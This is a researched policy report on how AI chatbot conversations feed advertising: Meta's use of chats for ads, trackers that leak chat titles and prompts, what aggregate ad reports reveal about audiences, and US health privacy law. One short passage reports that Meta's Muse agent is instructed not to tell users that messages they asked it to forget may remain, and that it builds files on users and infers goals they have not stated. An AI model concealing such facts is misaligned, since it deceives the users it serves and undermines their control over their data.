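Meta's own example is a chat about hiking. If a woman asks Meta AI in Messenger for an easy trail near her town, Meta may conclude that she likes hiking. She may then see ads for hiking boots and friends' posts about trails on Instagram, if she has linked it to the same Accounts Center.

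If Meta had shown the user an ad for hiking boots beside the answer, only the system choosing an ad for that screen would have received information about her interest in hiking. In the flow Meta describes, the recipients include the systems that rank posts and ads in another app. The setting also changes, because she asked an adviser for help and sees the result while looking at her friends' photographs. Meta also has to store her interest at least until she opens Instagram, and may keep it much longer, whereas an ad beside the answer requires no storage once the chat ends.

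Meta argues that it learns the same thing from a user's AI chat about hiking as it would if she posted a video about hiking or liked a hiking page. The type of information is the same, but the transmission principle is different, because people post videos for others to see, whereas she asked a question to get an answer. Meta could better compare chats to the videos people watch, which it has long used to choose ads even though viewers publish nothing. But as Nissenbaum argued against Zuckerberg, a practice does not become a norm just because a company has long followed it.

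Few people would mind Meta knowing that they like hiking, and some would be glad to find a walking group. But if the woman adds that she took up walking because her weekends have been lonely since her husband left, Meta's published exclusions do not clearly prevent that from influencing her ads too.

### The subjects Meta excludes

Meta says that it does not use conversations about the following topics to show people ads:

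- religious views
- sexual orientation
- political views
- health
- racial or ethnic origin
- philosophical beliefs
- trade union membership

This list is very close to the European definition of special category data, which also covers genetic data, biometric data that identifies a person, and sex life. Meta left the European Union out of the programme at launch, so it applies a largely European list outside Europe.

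The European list protects traits for which people have suffered persecution or discrimination, but it is less suited to protecting what people confide to an adviser. Meta's list omits debt, grief, unemployment and relationship trouble, though far more people presumably ask an assistant about unpaid bills than about their trade union. Addiction may or may not be covered. Alcohol dependence is clearly a health matter, but software might not recognise a man's remark that he bets more than he can afford as one. Meta introduces its list with "such as", so it may also exclude other subjects, but it does not name them.

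Meta's exclusion restricts which chats can influence ads, whereas OpenAI's published policy restricts where ads can appear. Meta promises that a chat about depression will not influence ads anywhere, but this promise does not cover a chat about a father's death. Because Meta AI carries no ads, Meta would already comply with even the strictest rule on ad placement.

Meta's rule only partly protects the woman who lost her job and cannot sleep. Her insomnia probably counts as health, but the list does not include unemployment, which is what a lender would most want to know about.

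The exclusion also applies only to ads, although techyes describes it as covering content in general. Under its privacy policy, Meta may personalise features, content and recommendations, but not ads, using "information with special protections" that people choose to provide. A conversation about depression could therefore change which posts a person sees.

This may let excluded subjects influence ads indirectly, because Meta also uses the content people view to choose ads. If someone's feed fills with videos about better sleep and she watches several, Meta could then show her ads for mattresses or meditation apps. Her interest in sleep videos would be a proxy for the excluded subject. Meta may have ways of preventing this, but its promise about conversation topics does not clearly cover such indirect use.

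A California jury found Meta liable in 2025 over data it had collected from the period-tracking app Flo, which gives outsiders another reason to want evidence beyond Meta's promise. Researchers could test the exclusion with matched simulated accounts, as they could test ChatGPT's use of sensitive chats. The simulated users would have to ignore recommended posts, because otherwise a difference in ads could come from what they watched rather than what they told the assistant.

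### Changes during 2026

In July 2026 Meta began using information from other businesses to personalise feeds and AI responses as well as ads. This information includes the games people play and their purchases on other websites, according to Meta's *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026). A woman who buys a tent may see more camping videos, and Meta AI could presumably use her purchase when answering her questions about holidays. Because Meta also collects the assistant's responses, an answer that reflected the purchase could influence her ads.

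Meta withdrew a setting that let people disconnect this outside activity from their accounts. Another setting still lets them stop Meta from using the activity to personalise ads and content, but it does not cover what they tell Meta AI.

A new version of Meta's privacy policy took effect on 23 July and includes details about AI that carries out tasks for users. According to ConductAtlas's comparison with the December version, Meta kept the advertising exclusion for specially protected information but added message metadata, "subject to applicable law", to the information it may use for personalisation.

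In September Meta released Muse, a separate agent that can read a person's email and carry out errands such as grocery shopping. According to TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), Meta says it does not share Muse's data with its advertising system. TIME examined Muse's internal instructions and found that the agent makes hourly updates to its files on users and the people they mention, and that it tries to infer goals users have not stated. Meta did not dispute these findings.

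Advertisers would learn much more from such files than that someone is interested in hiking, so the separation is important. Even with this separation, Meta offers a free version of Muse that it says will meet most people's needs. This is only modest evidence against the argument that free assistants need advertising based on conversations, because Muse had about four million users when TIME reported on it, and a company can subsidise a new product for a time.

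By default, Meta can use the queries Muse sends to its models, but users can turn this off, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). TIME found that when a user tells Muse to forget something, the original message may remain in the chat. Muse's instructions forbid it to mention this.

### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

On 30 October 2025, before the change to Meta AI took effect, 36 organisations asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to investigate Meta's plan and make the company suspend it. EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025) bases their request on an existing order against Meta and the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices.

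The FTC secured the order in 2020, when Meta was still called Facebook. It requires the company to assess the privacy risks of each new or modified practice, document safeguards and undergo an independent assessment every two years. The organisations argue that using AI chats to choose ads is clearly a new practice. They are probably right, but Meta could assess the risks and still go ahead. Their letter presents no evidence that Meta failed to do so. They ask the FTC to say publicly whether it has reviewed Meta's assessments.

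The order also forbids Meta from misrepresenting how far it keeps information private. The organisations complain that Meta launched its assistants in September 2023 but did not disclose any advertising use until October 2025. This argument is weaker, because Meta announced the use eleven weeks before it was due to start. It would be stronger if Meta had promised not to use the chats for ads, or had used them for ads before the announcement.

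Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive practices. The organisations call the plan deceptive because people reasonably expect companies not to make money from private chats without clear disclosure and consent. However, the letter quotes Meta's email to users, which mentioned both AI interactions and ads. In *Meta won’t allow users to opt out of targeted ads*, Ars Technica asked why Meta's initial notification did not directly mention AI. Meta spokesperson Emil Vazquez denied that the company was obscuring the change and said that anyone who clicked on the notification would immediately see that it concerned AI.

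A practice is unfair under Section 5 if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The lack of an opt-out helps the organisations argue that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury. Meta could reply that people can simply not use Meta AI, but they would then lose the assistant even for questions they don't mind Meta using. Substantial injury is harder to prove. The letter lists loss of privacy, discrimination through profiling, psychological harm and a chilling effect on what people say, but these were largely predictions because Meta had not yet started the practice.

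The organisations also asked the FTC to treat conversations with AI as sensitive by default. Companies would then need adults' opt-in consent to use them for advertising, and could not use minors' conversations at all.

The FTC had already begun an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It asked companies how they make money from user engagement and how they use or share personal information from conversations. The inquiry's findings could help show whether the predicted injuries are real.

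### Regulators in Japan and Britain

A working group of Japan's communications ministry questioned four companies about their practices in 2026. Meta confirmed that it uses adults' conversations with Meta AI for ads, which the group recorded as a change from the previous year. The following comparison from 日本時事新聞 is based mostly on the companies' own answers.

| Company | Ads inside its AI service | Use of conversations for ads |
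|---|---|---|
| Google | Search ads | Does not use Gemini chats for targeted ads |
| LINE Yahoo | Search and display ads | Matches ads to the current question; was considering using past chats |
| Meta | None | Uses chats by people aged 18 and over |
| TikTok | None | Does not use chats to personalise ads |

LINE Yahoo, like Meta, offered no way to opt out of this use of conversations. The working group recommended that the ministry promptly find out how companies use information from AI services for training and advertising, but it did not order any company to change its practices.

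Three British regulators issued warnings about Muse within hours of Meta launching it in the United Kingdom on 24 November 2026. Paul Arnold, chief executive of the data protection regulator, said that Meta must let people "meaningfully understand and control" how Muse uses their data, according to *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (Faisal, 2026). His warning did not concern ads chosen from Meta AI chats, but if the regulator applied the same standard to those ads, Meta would struggle to defend the lack of an opt-out.

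## What trackers and advertising reports reveal to other companies

OpenAI promises that advertisers will never see ChatGPT conversations and will receive only aggregate reports on their ads. Even if OpenAI keeps this promise, other companies can learn about a chat. Tracking code on a chatbot's web pages can send them part of it, and advertisers learn something from ordinary ad reports and clicks about the people who saw their ads.

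### How a chat title reaches an advertising company

Commercial websites routinely include small programs from other companies, called trackers, that count visits and show which ads led to sales. When a page opens, a tracker typically sends the page's title and address to the company that made the tracker, along with a cookie or another identifier for the visitor. On a shop's website, the title might be "Men's Running Shoes".

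A chatbot usually gives each conversation its own page, with a title that summarises the user's message. The chat of the woman who lost her job and cannot sleep might be titled "Insomnia after job loss". A tracker working as it does on a shop's website would send that title to an analytics or advertising company.

In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027) traced this process with a modified browser that logs what each program on a page reads and sends. On all nine chatbots they examined this way, trackers sent the title of a chat when the user returned to it, because opening another chat counts as a new page view. On six, trackers sent the title or the prompt as soon as the user submitted a message. You.com put the prompt in the page's address, so any tracker that collected the address also collected the prompt. Microsoft Clarity, a tool that records visits so designers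 can replay them, captured prompts on two chatbots directly from the box where the user typed.

The researchers consider this capture inadvertent, because the makers of these trackers designed them for pages whose titles reveal little. But the chatbot company chooses to install the tracker, which makes it the sender in terms of contextual integrity, whether or not it realises what it is sending. The user wrote to get an answer, but the company sends the information to measure how people use its website, which is a different transmission principle.

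### What three studies found

Two other teams measured the same problem. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) studied popular chatbots in the browser. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues), led by the Madrid research institute IMDEA Networks, also covered Android apps.

| | Bekos and colleagues | Jazlan and colleagues | Oliveira and colleagues |
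|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 42 websites, including 17 for education, health or legal help | 20 websites | 9 websites and 8 Android apps |
| Test messages | Weather and dentists; on specialised sites, subjects such as anxiety and immigration status | "Pregnancy test near me" | Questions about a medical condition |
| Main result | 21 sent chat titles to trackers and nine sent verbatim prompts | 17 shared data with third parties, and 15 shared chat addresses or identifiers | 6 websites and 3 apps sent chat addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots to third parties |

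Specialised chatbots were about as likely to leak as general ones. Bekos and colleagues found that 13 of the 25 general chatbots and eight of the 17 specialised ones sent titles. One test prompt that leaked from the health chatbots read, in part, "I've been feeling really anxious and having trouble sleeping lately". Legal chatbots leaked prompts about a user's immigration status. More than 70% of the tracker traffic from general chatbots went to Google, Microsoft, ByteDance and Meta, so a user who switches assistants may still send data to the same companies.

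Jazlan and colleagues found that Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent Microsoft Clarity readable text from the user's message and the chatbot's reply. All three privacy policies list some outside companies but omit Clarity. Genspark also sent Google Maps the user's whole request to display a map, when coordinates would have been enough.

Only Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no third parties in that study. This is less reassuring for Gemini and Meta AI, because Google and Meta run their own advertising businesses. The result also depends on what counts as a third party. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Oliveira and colleagues counted Google's advertising and analytics services as third parties even on Google's own chatbot. Zahn reports in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* that Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat were the three websites in the Oliveira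 study that passed on chat titles. Perplexity's Android app sent the text that users typed to Wingify, a software-testing service.

A chat title reveals much more when the recipient also knows whose chat it is. Of the 13 general chatbots that leaked titles or prompts in the study by Bekos and colleagues, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, and on eight of them the same company received both. A service called AI Lawyer sent the chat title and the email address to Meta and ByteDance in a single request. Many chatbots hash the address first, but a large advertising company can still match the hash to addresses it already holds.

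### Cookie choices, paid plans and private chats

Oliveira and colleagues ran their tests in Spain in May 2026. They varied whether the user accepted, rejected or ignored cookies, and whether she was a guest or had a free or paid account. Rijo reports that 80.8% of the third-party services stayed active after the user rejected non-essential cookies. Some of these active services may have received nothing about the conversation. Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, reports that trackers on four of the nine assistants continued to collect data after a refusal.

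When a Claude user accepted all cookies, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, forwarded data about her activity to eleven advertising platforms through its own servers, where an ad blocker could not block it. Anthropic stopped forwarding the data when she refused the cookies.

The researchers found no clear difference between free and paid accounts, so paying for a plan without ads may remove the ads but not the trackers. They tested each combination of settings only once, after pilot runs had given consistent results, and they did not test business plans.

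Private or temporary chats exposed less to third parties than ordinary chats did. Jazlan and colleagues tested these modes on the seven chatbots that offered them and saw no content or identifying information reach a third party, though they tried only one short chat on each service. The companies describe the modes mainly as limits on memory and model training, so users who want to avoid trackers may not know that the modes help.

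### Is the leaked information used to choose ads?

None of the three studies shows that a chat title influenced an ad. The researchers could see data leaving the user's device, but not what Google or Meta did with it. According to Zahn, Oliveira and colleagues stress that they have no evidence that the recipients read conversations. They placed test links inside Grok chats and recorded 70 visits from 70 internet addresses in 14 countries. A person or program had evidently found the links, but the visits do not show who was responsible. On Perplexity, the company's own software repeatedly opened such links.

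IMDEA Networks published early results on four assistants in May. In *LeakyLM*, the blogger ndurner objected that for ChatGPT and Claude these results showed only addresses, titles and identifiers reaching other companies, not readable chats. This is a fair correction, because the address of a private chat is of little use without access to the account. Grok is a more serious case because it made chat links public by default, so a company that received the address could open the whole conversation. Perplexity did the same for people without an account. The objection is also weaker for titles, since one such as "Insomnia after job loss" reveals the main facts by itself.

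The studies may also have missed some leaks, because measurements in a browser cannot capture what a company's servers later pass to other companies. Jazlan and colleagues saw ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot send analytics data to each chatbot's own addresses, but did not count this as sharing with a third party.

ChatGPT was among the 21 services that leaked chat titles in the study by Bekos and colleagues. Meta received the titles and Google received users' email addresses. OpenAI's promise concerns companies that buy ads in ChatGPT, so this does not show that OpenAI broke it. But a user who hears that advertisers cannot see her chats would hardly expect Meta, one of the world's largest advertising companies, to receive the titles.

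### How the companies responded

Before Bekos and colleagues submitted their paper, OpenAI and xAI, which makes Grok, removed the trackers the researchers had observed. TheLawGPT, a legal chatbot, fixed its leak by changing the tracker's settings after the researchers contacted it. Four other companies forwarded the warning to their teams, and two only acknowledged it.

According to Cornelißen, Perplexity stopped sending chat addresses to Meta in April 2026, possibly because of an American class action. OpenAI updated its privacy policy in August to mention third-party trackers. As of the IMDEA team's September manuscript, xAI had not answered their April warning, and Grok's chat links were still public on 10 September. Spain's data protection authority asked for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, to discuss the issue.

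Users could not easily have learned about these flows from the companies. In IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026), the researcher Guillermo Suárez-Tangil says that privacy policies mention advertising trackers and "business partners" but never clearly state that the shared information includes conversations. The lawyer Jorge García Herrero, who worked on the study, thinks a warning about this should be as prominent as the familiar one that AI can make mistakes.

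The technical fixes are fairly simple. A chatbot company can use a neutral page title, remove chat identifiers from the addresses that trackers receive, and keep session-recording tools off pages that contain conversations. American regulators have already acted against health websites over similar tracking code, so chatbot companies had some warning.

### Why advertising reports reveal something about an audience

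A chatbot company that removed every tracker would still have to tell advertisers how their ads performed. Hogan and colleagues prove that any advertising system useful to advertisers must reveal something about the people who see the ads, even if it reports only totals.

In the test of two meal-kit ads, suppose that 3% of parents and 1% of other people buy a kit after seeing the ad with a toddler, while 2% of both groups buy one after seeing the ad without a toddler. These figures are made up for illustration. The company shows each ad to 10,000 people. If 60% of the audience are parents, the toddler ad produces 220 sales and the other ad produces 200. If only 20% are parents, the toddler ad produces 140 sales and the other ad still produces 200. The company can easily tell the two audiences apart from these sales without learning which people are parents.

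The general argument runs as follows:

1. In a useful system, people tend to see ads that match them and to respond more often to those ads. The network usually credits a sale to the right ad, and its report is accurate enough to show which ad did better.
2. A change in the audience therefore changes the report. With more parents, for example, the toddler ad sells more.
3. An advertiser can reason backwards from the report to the audience.
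4. To prevent this for every trait, the network would have to produce the same report whatever the audience was like. Such a report could not help the advertiser choose between its ads.

Many proposals for more private advertising rely on differential privacy. The network adds random noise to the totals so that a report would look almost the same with or without any one person's data. This makes it hard to tell whether a particular mother bought a meal kit. But noise of three or four sales cannot hide the difference between 220 sales and 140, because that difference comes from thousands of people.

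Noise can hide the pattern in a small campaign, but an advertiser can compensate by showing its ads to more people. The strength of differential privacy is set by a number called epsilon, and smaller values mean more noise. Suppose an advertiser could tell two audiences apart at least five times in six without noise, using *n* people. Hogan and colleagues calculate that if the private system targets ads equally well, the advertiser can still succeed about 77% of the time with fewer than 100*n*/epsilon people. At an epsilon of 0.5, this is at most 200 times as many. In the researchers' simulations, the noise had a smaller relative effect on larger campaigns, so large advertisers lose less than small ones.

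The theorem shows that some trait of the audience will leak, but the trait may be harmless, such as parents' liking for quick dinners. However, the same method works for sensitive traits, and advertisers can learn more each time they repeat it. Hogan and colleagues cite commercial audiences with names such as "heavy buyers of pregnancy tests". A lender could show two ads beside chats about sleep, with only one ad mentioning job loss, and learn whether people who sleep badly are also likely to be out of work.

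Such findings are more personal when the advertiser already knows who is in the audience. If an advertiser learns that the members of one science-fiction book club have an unusually high rate of cancer, it has learned something about those particular people, rather than a general fact such as that smoking causes cancer. Advertisers likewise know who is on the lists they upload to ChatGPT. The supplement company that uploads its insomnia customers, for example, could test two ads and apply what it learned to everyone in its own file. OpenAI's minimum list size guarantees an audience large enough for a fairly reliable test.

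Hogan and colleagues suggest attribute privacy, which protects chosen traits of the whole group. For a trait such as depression, the report would have to look much the same whether everyone in the audience had it or nobody did. Advertisers could no longer research that trait but could still compare ads in other ways. Somebody would have to decide which traits to protect, and the surveys the researchers collected offer some guidance. People consistently rejected targeting based on health, political beliefs or sexuality but accepted targeting based on age or gender.

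### What an advertiser learns from a click

An advertiser can learn something about a person who clicks on its ad. Suppose a lender buys an ad in ChatGPT with the context hint "people between jobs", and the woman who lost her job clicks on it. The lender chooses the web page that the ad opens, so it can give this ad its own page and infer that anyone who arrives there has probably been discussing unemployment. If she enters her name to get a quote, the lender can add that guess to her record, even though OpenAI has not shown it anything she wrote.

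Aggregate reporting cannot prevent this, because the lender learns it from her visit to its own website. The guess may be wrong, because hints are inexact and she might have been asking on her brother's behalf. With a broader hint, such as "people comparing loans", her click would reveal little beyond what she was about to tell the lender anyway. The risk therefore depends on how narrowly OpenAI lets advertisers describe the conversations they want to advertise in.

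Ads can also reveal something about people who never click. Hogan and colleagues point out that targeted ads contain information about their audience. Someone who shares a computer with another person might guess from a run of loan offers that the other person is short of money. Software could make similar guesses about many people at once. Jazlan and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models inferred sensitive traits from innocuous text, and a list of the ads a person has seen would probably offer similar clues. They also cite an audit that found AI browser extensions sharing the content of web pages with trackers, and such a list could reach another company that way.

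## Health disclosures and American health privacy law

Suppose a man tells an AI assistant that he has been depressed since the spring and that his doctor has offered him the antidepressant sertraline, then asks whether it will make him gain weight. No single American rule governs what the company may do with this message. Different laws can cover the same words depending on whether a hospital, a health app or a chatbot company holds them, and many of those laws apply only when the information is disclosed to someone else. OpenAI and Meta choose ads with their own systems and say they do not show conversations to advertisers, so their legal obligations depend largely on whether the law limits internal use as well as disclosure.

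### Why HIPAA usually does not apply

Most Americans who talk about medical privacy are thinking of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its privacy rule binds health insurers, clearinghouses that process medical claims, and doctors and hospitals that bill electronically. It also binds their "business associates", the contractors that handle patient information for them. Other companies can receive the same information without having any duties under HIPAA.

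HIPAA protects the note the man's doctor writes when he describes his depression to her, but it does not protect the message he sends a consumer assistant about it, even if he pastes in the doctor's note. According to the law firm Nelson Hardiman, HIPAA does not cover what consumers tell "chatbot therapists" or fitness companies, because they are volunteering the information to organisations that are neither traditional providers nor insurers.

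HIPAA would apply if a hospital offered its patients an assistant and a technology company ran it under contract. The company would then be a business associate, and in general neither it nor the hospital could disclose the man's messages for marketing, or use them for marketing internally, without his written authorisation. HIPAA would therefore deal with most of the advertising problem if it applied, but whether it applies depends on who holds the information, not on how sensitive it is.

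Users cannot easily tell whether HIPAA protects their health information. GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, advertised with a seal reading "HIPAA Secure: Patient Data Protected". According to the Justice Department's *Digital Healthcare Platform Ordered to Pay Civil Penalties and Take Corrective Action*, HIPAA did not cover GoodRx, and the company had never complied with the law's requirements.

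### The cases against GoodRx and BetterHelp

In 2023 the FTC settled with GoodRx and with BetterHelp, an online counselling service, over health information that both had sent to advertising platforms. It relied mainly on the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, which also applies to companies that HIPAA does not cover.

More than 55 million people had visited or used GoodRx since January 2017. The FTC alleged that the company promised never to share personal health information with advertisers, but shared information about users' medications and conditions with Facebook, Google, the advertising company Criteo and others. In August 2019 GoodRx compiled lists of people who had bought particular drugs, such as those for heart disease and blood pressure. It uploaded their email addresses, telephone numbers and mobile advertising IDs to Facebook, which matched them to profiles so that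 GoodRx could show these people health ads.

Advertisers can now upload the same kinds of identifiers to ChatGPT. A pharmacy that uploaded a list of customers who buy antidepressants would make much the same disclosure to OpenAI that the FTC objected to when the recipient was Facebook.

BetterHelp's customers had told it roughly what the man told his assistant. To sign up, they had to complete a questionnaire that, according to the FTC, asked about depression, suicidal thoughts and medication. The FTC's *BetterHelp, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2023) quotes the assurance they saw as they answered, that their information would "stay private between you and your counselor". BetterHelp then used information from the questionnaire and sign-up process for advertising, and disclosed it to Facebook, Pinterest, Snapchat and Criteo.

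GoodRx paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million, about 0.2% of its 2021 revenue. BetterHelp paid $7.8 million, which the FTC used for partial refunds to customers. Neither company admitted the allegations, and GoodRx said it had dealt with the problem almost three years earlier.

The bans matter more than the payments. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) permanently bars GoodRx from disclosing health information to third parties for advertising, even if users consent. For most other purposes, GoodRx needs users' "affirmative express consent" to share health information, and it cannot obtain that consent through general terms of use or a manipulative design.

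The FTC's *Decision and Order* against BetterHelp likewise bans disclosure of health information for advertising, even if the customer consents. It also stops BetterHelp from giving platforms other personal details, such as an email address, for use in targeting that person. Even an email address from BetterHelp's files reveals that its owner has probably sought counselling.

Both orders cover inferences. The GoodRx order defines health information to include anything derived from a person's activities that leads to a determination that they have a condition or take a drug. The BetterHelp order's definition includes "proxy, derivative, inferred, emergent, or algorithmic data". If either company concluded from a man's questions about sertraline that he was depressed, it could not pass on the questions or the conclusion.

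Neither ban covers internal targeting. *A healthy dose of consent*, a commentary by Olivero and Zweifel-Keegan for a privacy professionals' association, describes GoodRx as promising not to use health data for advertising at all. The order is narrower. It bans disclosure to third parties, and it defines advertising as promotion on or through other companies' websites, apps and services. GoodRx could comply and still use what it knows about a visitor's prescriptions to choose ads on its own website.

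The GoodRx order also exempts contextual advertising, which it defines as "non-personalized" advertising during the consumer's current interaction with the company's website or app. The company may not disclose the consumer's information to another third party, build a profile from it, or use it to change what the consumer sees later. Targeting ads by the current chat alone, with no memory, comes close to this definition. But the exemption fits a web page about depression better than a chat, because the order does not explain whether an ad can be "non-personalized" when the company chose it using a person's own account of their illness.

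The FTC's complaints went further than the bans by charging both companies with unfairness for failing to get consent before they used health information for advertising, as well as before they disclosed it. WilmerHale's *FTC Brings First-of-Its-Kind Enforcement Action Against GoodRx* (2023) infers that the FTC may regard any use of health data for ads without express consent as unlawful, even if the company's privacy policy mentions it. On that reading, a sentence in an assistant company's privacy policy would not be enough to let it choose ads based on the man's message.

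This reading is plausible but untested. Both companies had broken explicit promises and sent data to outsiders, so the FTC did not have to show that internal use alone was unlawful. Both also settled, so no court ruled on the theory. To prove unfairness, the FTC must also show a substantial injury. In the GoodRx case it pointed to stigma, embarrassment and distress, and to possible effects on employment, housing and insurance. Most of these harms arise when somebody else learns about the illness, so they are harder to show when a company's own software picks an ad without revealing the reason to anyone. The FTC could still argue that an ad exploited the man's condition.

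### When sharing counts as a breach

GoodRx's penalty was for violating the Health Breach Notification Rule, which the FTC issued in 2009 for companies that keep health records outside HIPAA. If someone acquires a person's identifiable health information from such a record without that person's authorisation, the company must notify the person and the FTC, and in larger cases the media. The FTC had never enforced the rule before the GoodRx case.

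Olivero and Zweifel-Keegan explain that the FTC argued GoodRx's own decision to send the information was a breach, even though nobody had hacked the company, because Facebook and the others had acquired it without users' authorisation. The chatbot companies whose trackers sent chat titles to advertising platforms could face a similar argument if their products fell under the rule.

The rule covers only a "personal health record", an electronic record that can draw on several sources and that a company manages mainly for the individual. GoodRx's records qualified because they combined information users entered with purchase confirmations from the firms that administer drug benefits. The FTC did not charge BetterHelp under the rule. Christine Wilson, then an FTC commissioner, explained in a statement published with the FTC analysis that BetterHelp's information came only from its customers.

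In 2024 the FTC amended the rule to cover products with the technical capacity to draw information from multiple sources. An assistant that has only what the man types looks more like BetterHelp. One that can also import his hospital records and watch data comes much closer to the definition, so features such as the separate health area in ChatGPT may bring new duties. However, the company would have a breach to report only if the information reached an outsider, so it could use the same records to rank ads internally without triggering the rule.

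### The Flo Health verdict

Women who used the period-tracking app Flo found a remedy in a law unrelated to medicine. Flo required new users to complete a survey, which first asked whether they wanted to get pregnant or just track their cycle, then asked for the date and length of their periods. Although Flo had promised confidentiality, Meta received records containing information about users' menstruation and pregnancies through a Meta software kit in the app.

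On 1 August 2025 a jury unanimously found that Meta had violated the California Invasion of Privacy Act by eavesdropping on or recording these communications without consent. The jury deliberated for about three hours, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025). In that order, issued in September, Judge James Donato refused to overturn the verdict, grant a new trial or break up the class of users.

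During the trial, the judge saw "an insurmountable problem" with a claim against Flo under California's medical confidentiality statute, because the evidence did not fit the statute's definitions of a patient, a provider of health care or medical information. Flo settled before he ruled on the claim. Like HIPAA, the statute depends on roles such as patient and provider, so a user of a general assistant could face the same difficulty.

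The wiretapping law also allows much larger sums than the FTC obtained. It provides $5,000 per violation, and users need not prove any harm beyond the recording itself. Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025) reported the users' lawyer's estimate that 1.6 million people might claim. At one violation each, Meta would owe $8 billion. At a hearing on 30 September 2025, the judge favoured the users' plan for paying claims but did not rule.

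The users have yet to receive money from the verdict. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlements*, which set deadlines in October 2026, said only that they would hear about it later. The notice concerned settlements with three other companies, totaling $59.5 million: Google ($48 million), Flo ($8 million) and the analytics firm Flurry ($3.5 million). On 29 October 2026 the judge said he would approve these settlements, but he cut the lawyers' $19 million fee request by 5%, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*.

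Meta faces a similar case over trackers on healthcare providers' websites. A federal judge in California certified four classes of Facebook users in November 2026, according to Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*.

The Flo verdict should worry companies that collect chats through trackers on another company's chatbot, but it is much less useful against the company that runs the assistant. The women thought they were communicating with Flo and did not know that Meta was recording their answers. The man asking about sertraline knows that the assistant's company receives his message. He objects to what the company does with it afterwards, which a law against eavesdropping does not clearly address.

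### Healthline and the limits of a stated purpose

California's settlement with Healthline, a publisher of health articles, came closer to that complaint. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that Healthline shared the titles of articles people read with advertisers and their vendors. One was "Newly Diagnosed with HIV? Important Things to Know", and another was the title of a guide for people newly diagnosed with multiple sclerosis. Readers had not told Healthline about a diagnosis, but advertisers could infer one from the title and add it to the reader's profile.

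Healthline also kept sending data to more than a dozen companies after people had opted out. It agreed to pay $1.55 million in a settlement that became final on 28 July 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

Bonta relied partly on the purpose limitation principle in the California Consumer Privacy Act. A business may process personal information only for the purpose for which it was collected, or for another disclosed, compatible purpose. Simpson Thacher's *California AG Fines Healthline $1.55 Million for Privacy Violations* (2025) notes that a compatible purpose must also match the consumer's reasonable expectations. Healthline's privacy policy arguably described the sharing in general terms, but Hogan Lovells' *CCPA compliance in the health sector* reports that Bonta found the sharing went beyond what readers expected or knew.

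This principle is the closest American law comes to contextual integrity, though it doesn't use the theory's terms. The reader opened an article to learn about HIV, and the norm of that setting limited where the title could be sent, regardless of what the privacy policy said. The principle also covers how a business processes information internally, so in theory it can limit the business's own ad targeting. If the man asks an assistant about sertraline, the state could argue that he expects the company to use his question to answer him, not to target ads.

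The company would reply that users come to expect such ads once they have seen enough of them. Nissenbaum's theory also faces the problem that entrenched practices can shape expectations, but it has a second stage for judging whether the new expectation is a good one, which California's test lacks.

Bonta distinguished article titles that suggest a diagnosis from articles of general interest. Marmor and Shively (2025) observe that he did not have to decide whether even titles that suggest a diagnosis were "sensitive personal information", a category with its own protections. PPC Land's *Healthline settles largest CCPA violation case for $1.55 million* reports that Healthline may not share such titles with third parties. A title such as "Sertraline and weight gain" would be hard to classify, because many of its readers will be taking an antidepressant but others will be students or worried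 relatives.

### Three state statutes

Washington, Maryland and Utah have passed laws that restrict internal use more directly. The laws differ mainly in what they let a user agree to and which companies they cover.

Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 protects "consumer health data", meaning information that can be linked to a person and identifies their past, present or future physical or mental health. The definition includes conditions, treatment, medication and health data that a company infers from other information, expressly including inferences made with algorithms or machine learning. The Act therefore applies whether a man tells a company that he is depressed or the company infers it from his sleep and shopping.

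A company may collect this data only with consent for a specified purpose, or as far as necessary to provide a product or service the person has requested. The Act defines "collect" to include inferring, retaining and otherwise processing data. The assistant can read and answer the message about sertraline without asking for consent, because the man requested an answer. The company would need his opt-in consent to use the message to choose an ad, because that is a different purpose. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

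The company would need the user's separate consent to share the data with another company, unless the sharing was necessary to provide what the user requested. To sell the data, it would need a signed authorisation that names the buyer, describes the data and the purpose, and expires after a year. The company may not require this signature as a condition of service. Lawmakers presumably intended that few people would sign such an authorisation for an advertiser.

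A company that sells advertising space but doesn't share the data can argue that it has sold no data and so needs only ordinary consent. Washington residents can sue under the state's consumer protection law, so enforcement does not depend entirely on the attorney general.

The Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024 bars companies from selling sensitive data. They may collect, process or share it only where this is "strictly necessary" to provide or maintain a specific product or service that the consumer requested. Both restrictions apply even if the consumer consents. The law took effect in October 2025 and applies to processing from April 2026.

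Sensitive data includes health data, and the restriction covers internal processing. The company could argue that it needs ads to keep the assistant free, but this would be hard to defend, because an assistant can answer a question about sertraline without using the question to choose an ad, and even a service that depends on advertising can choose ads in some other way. The attorney general enforces the law.

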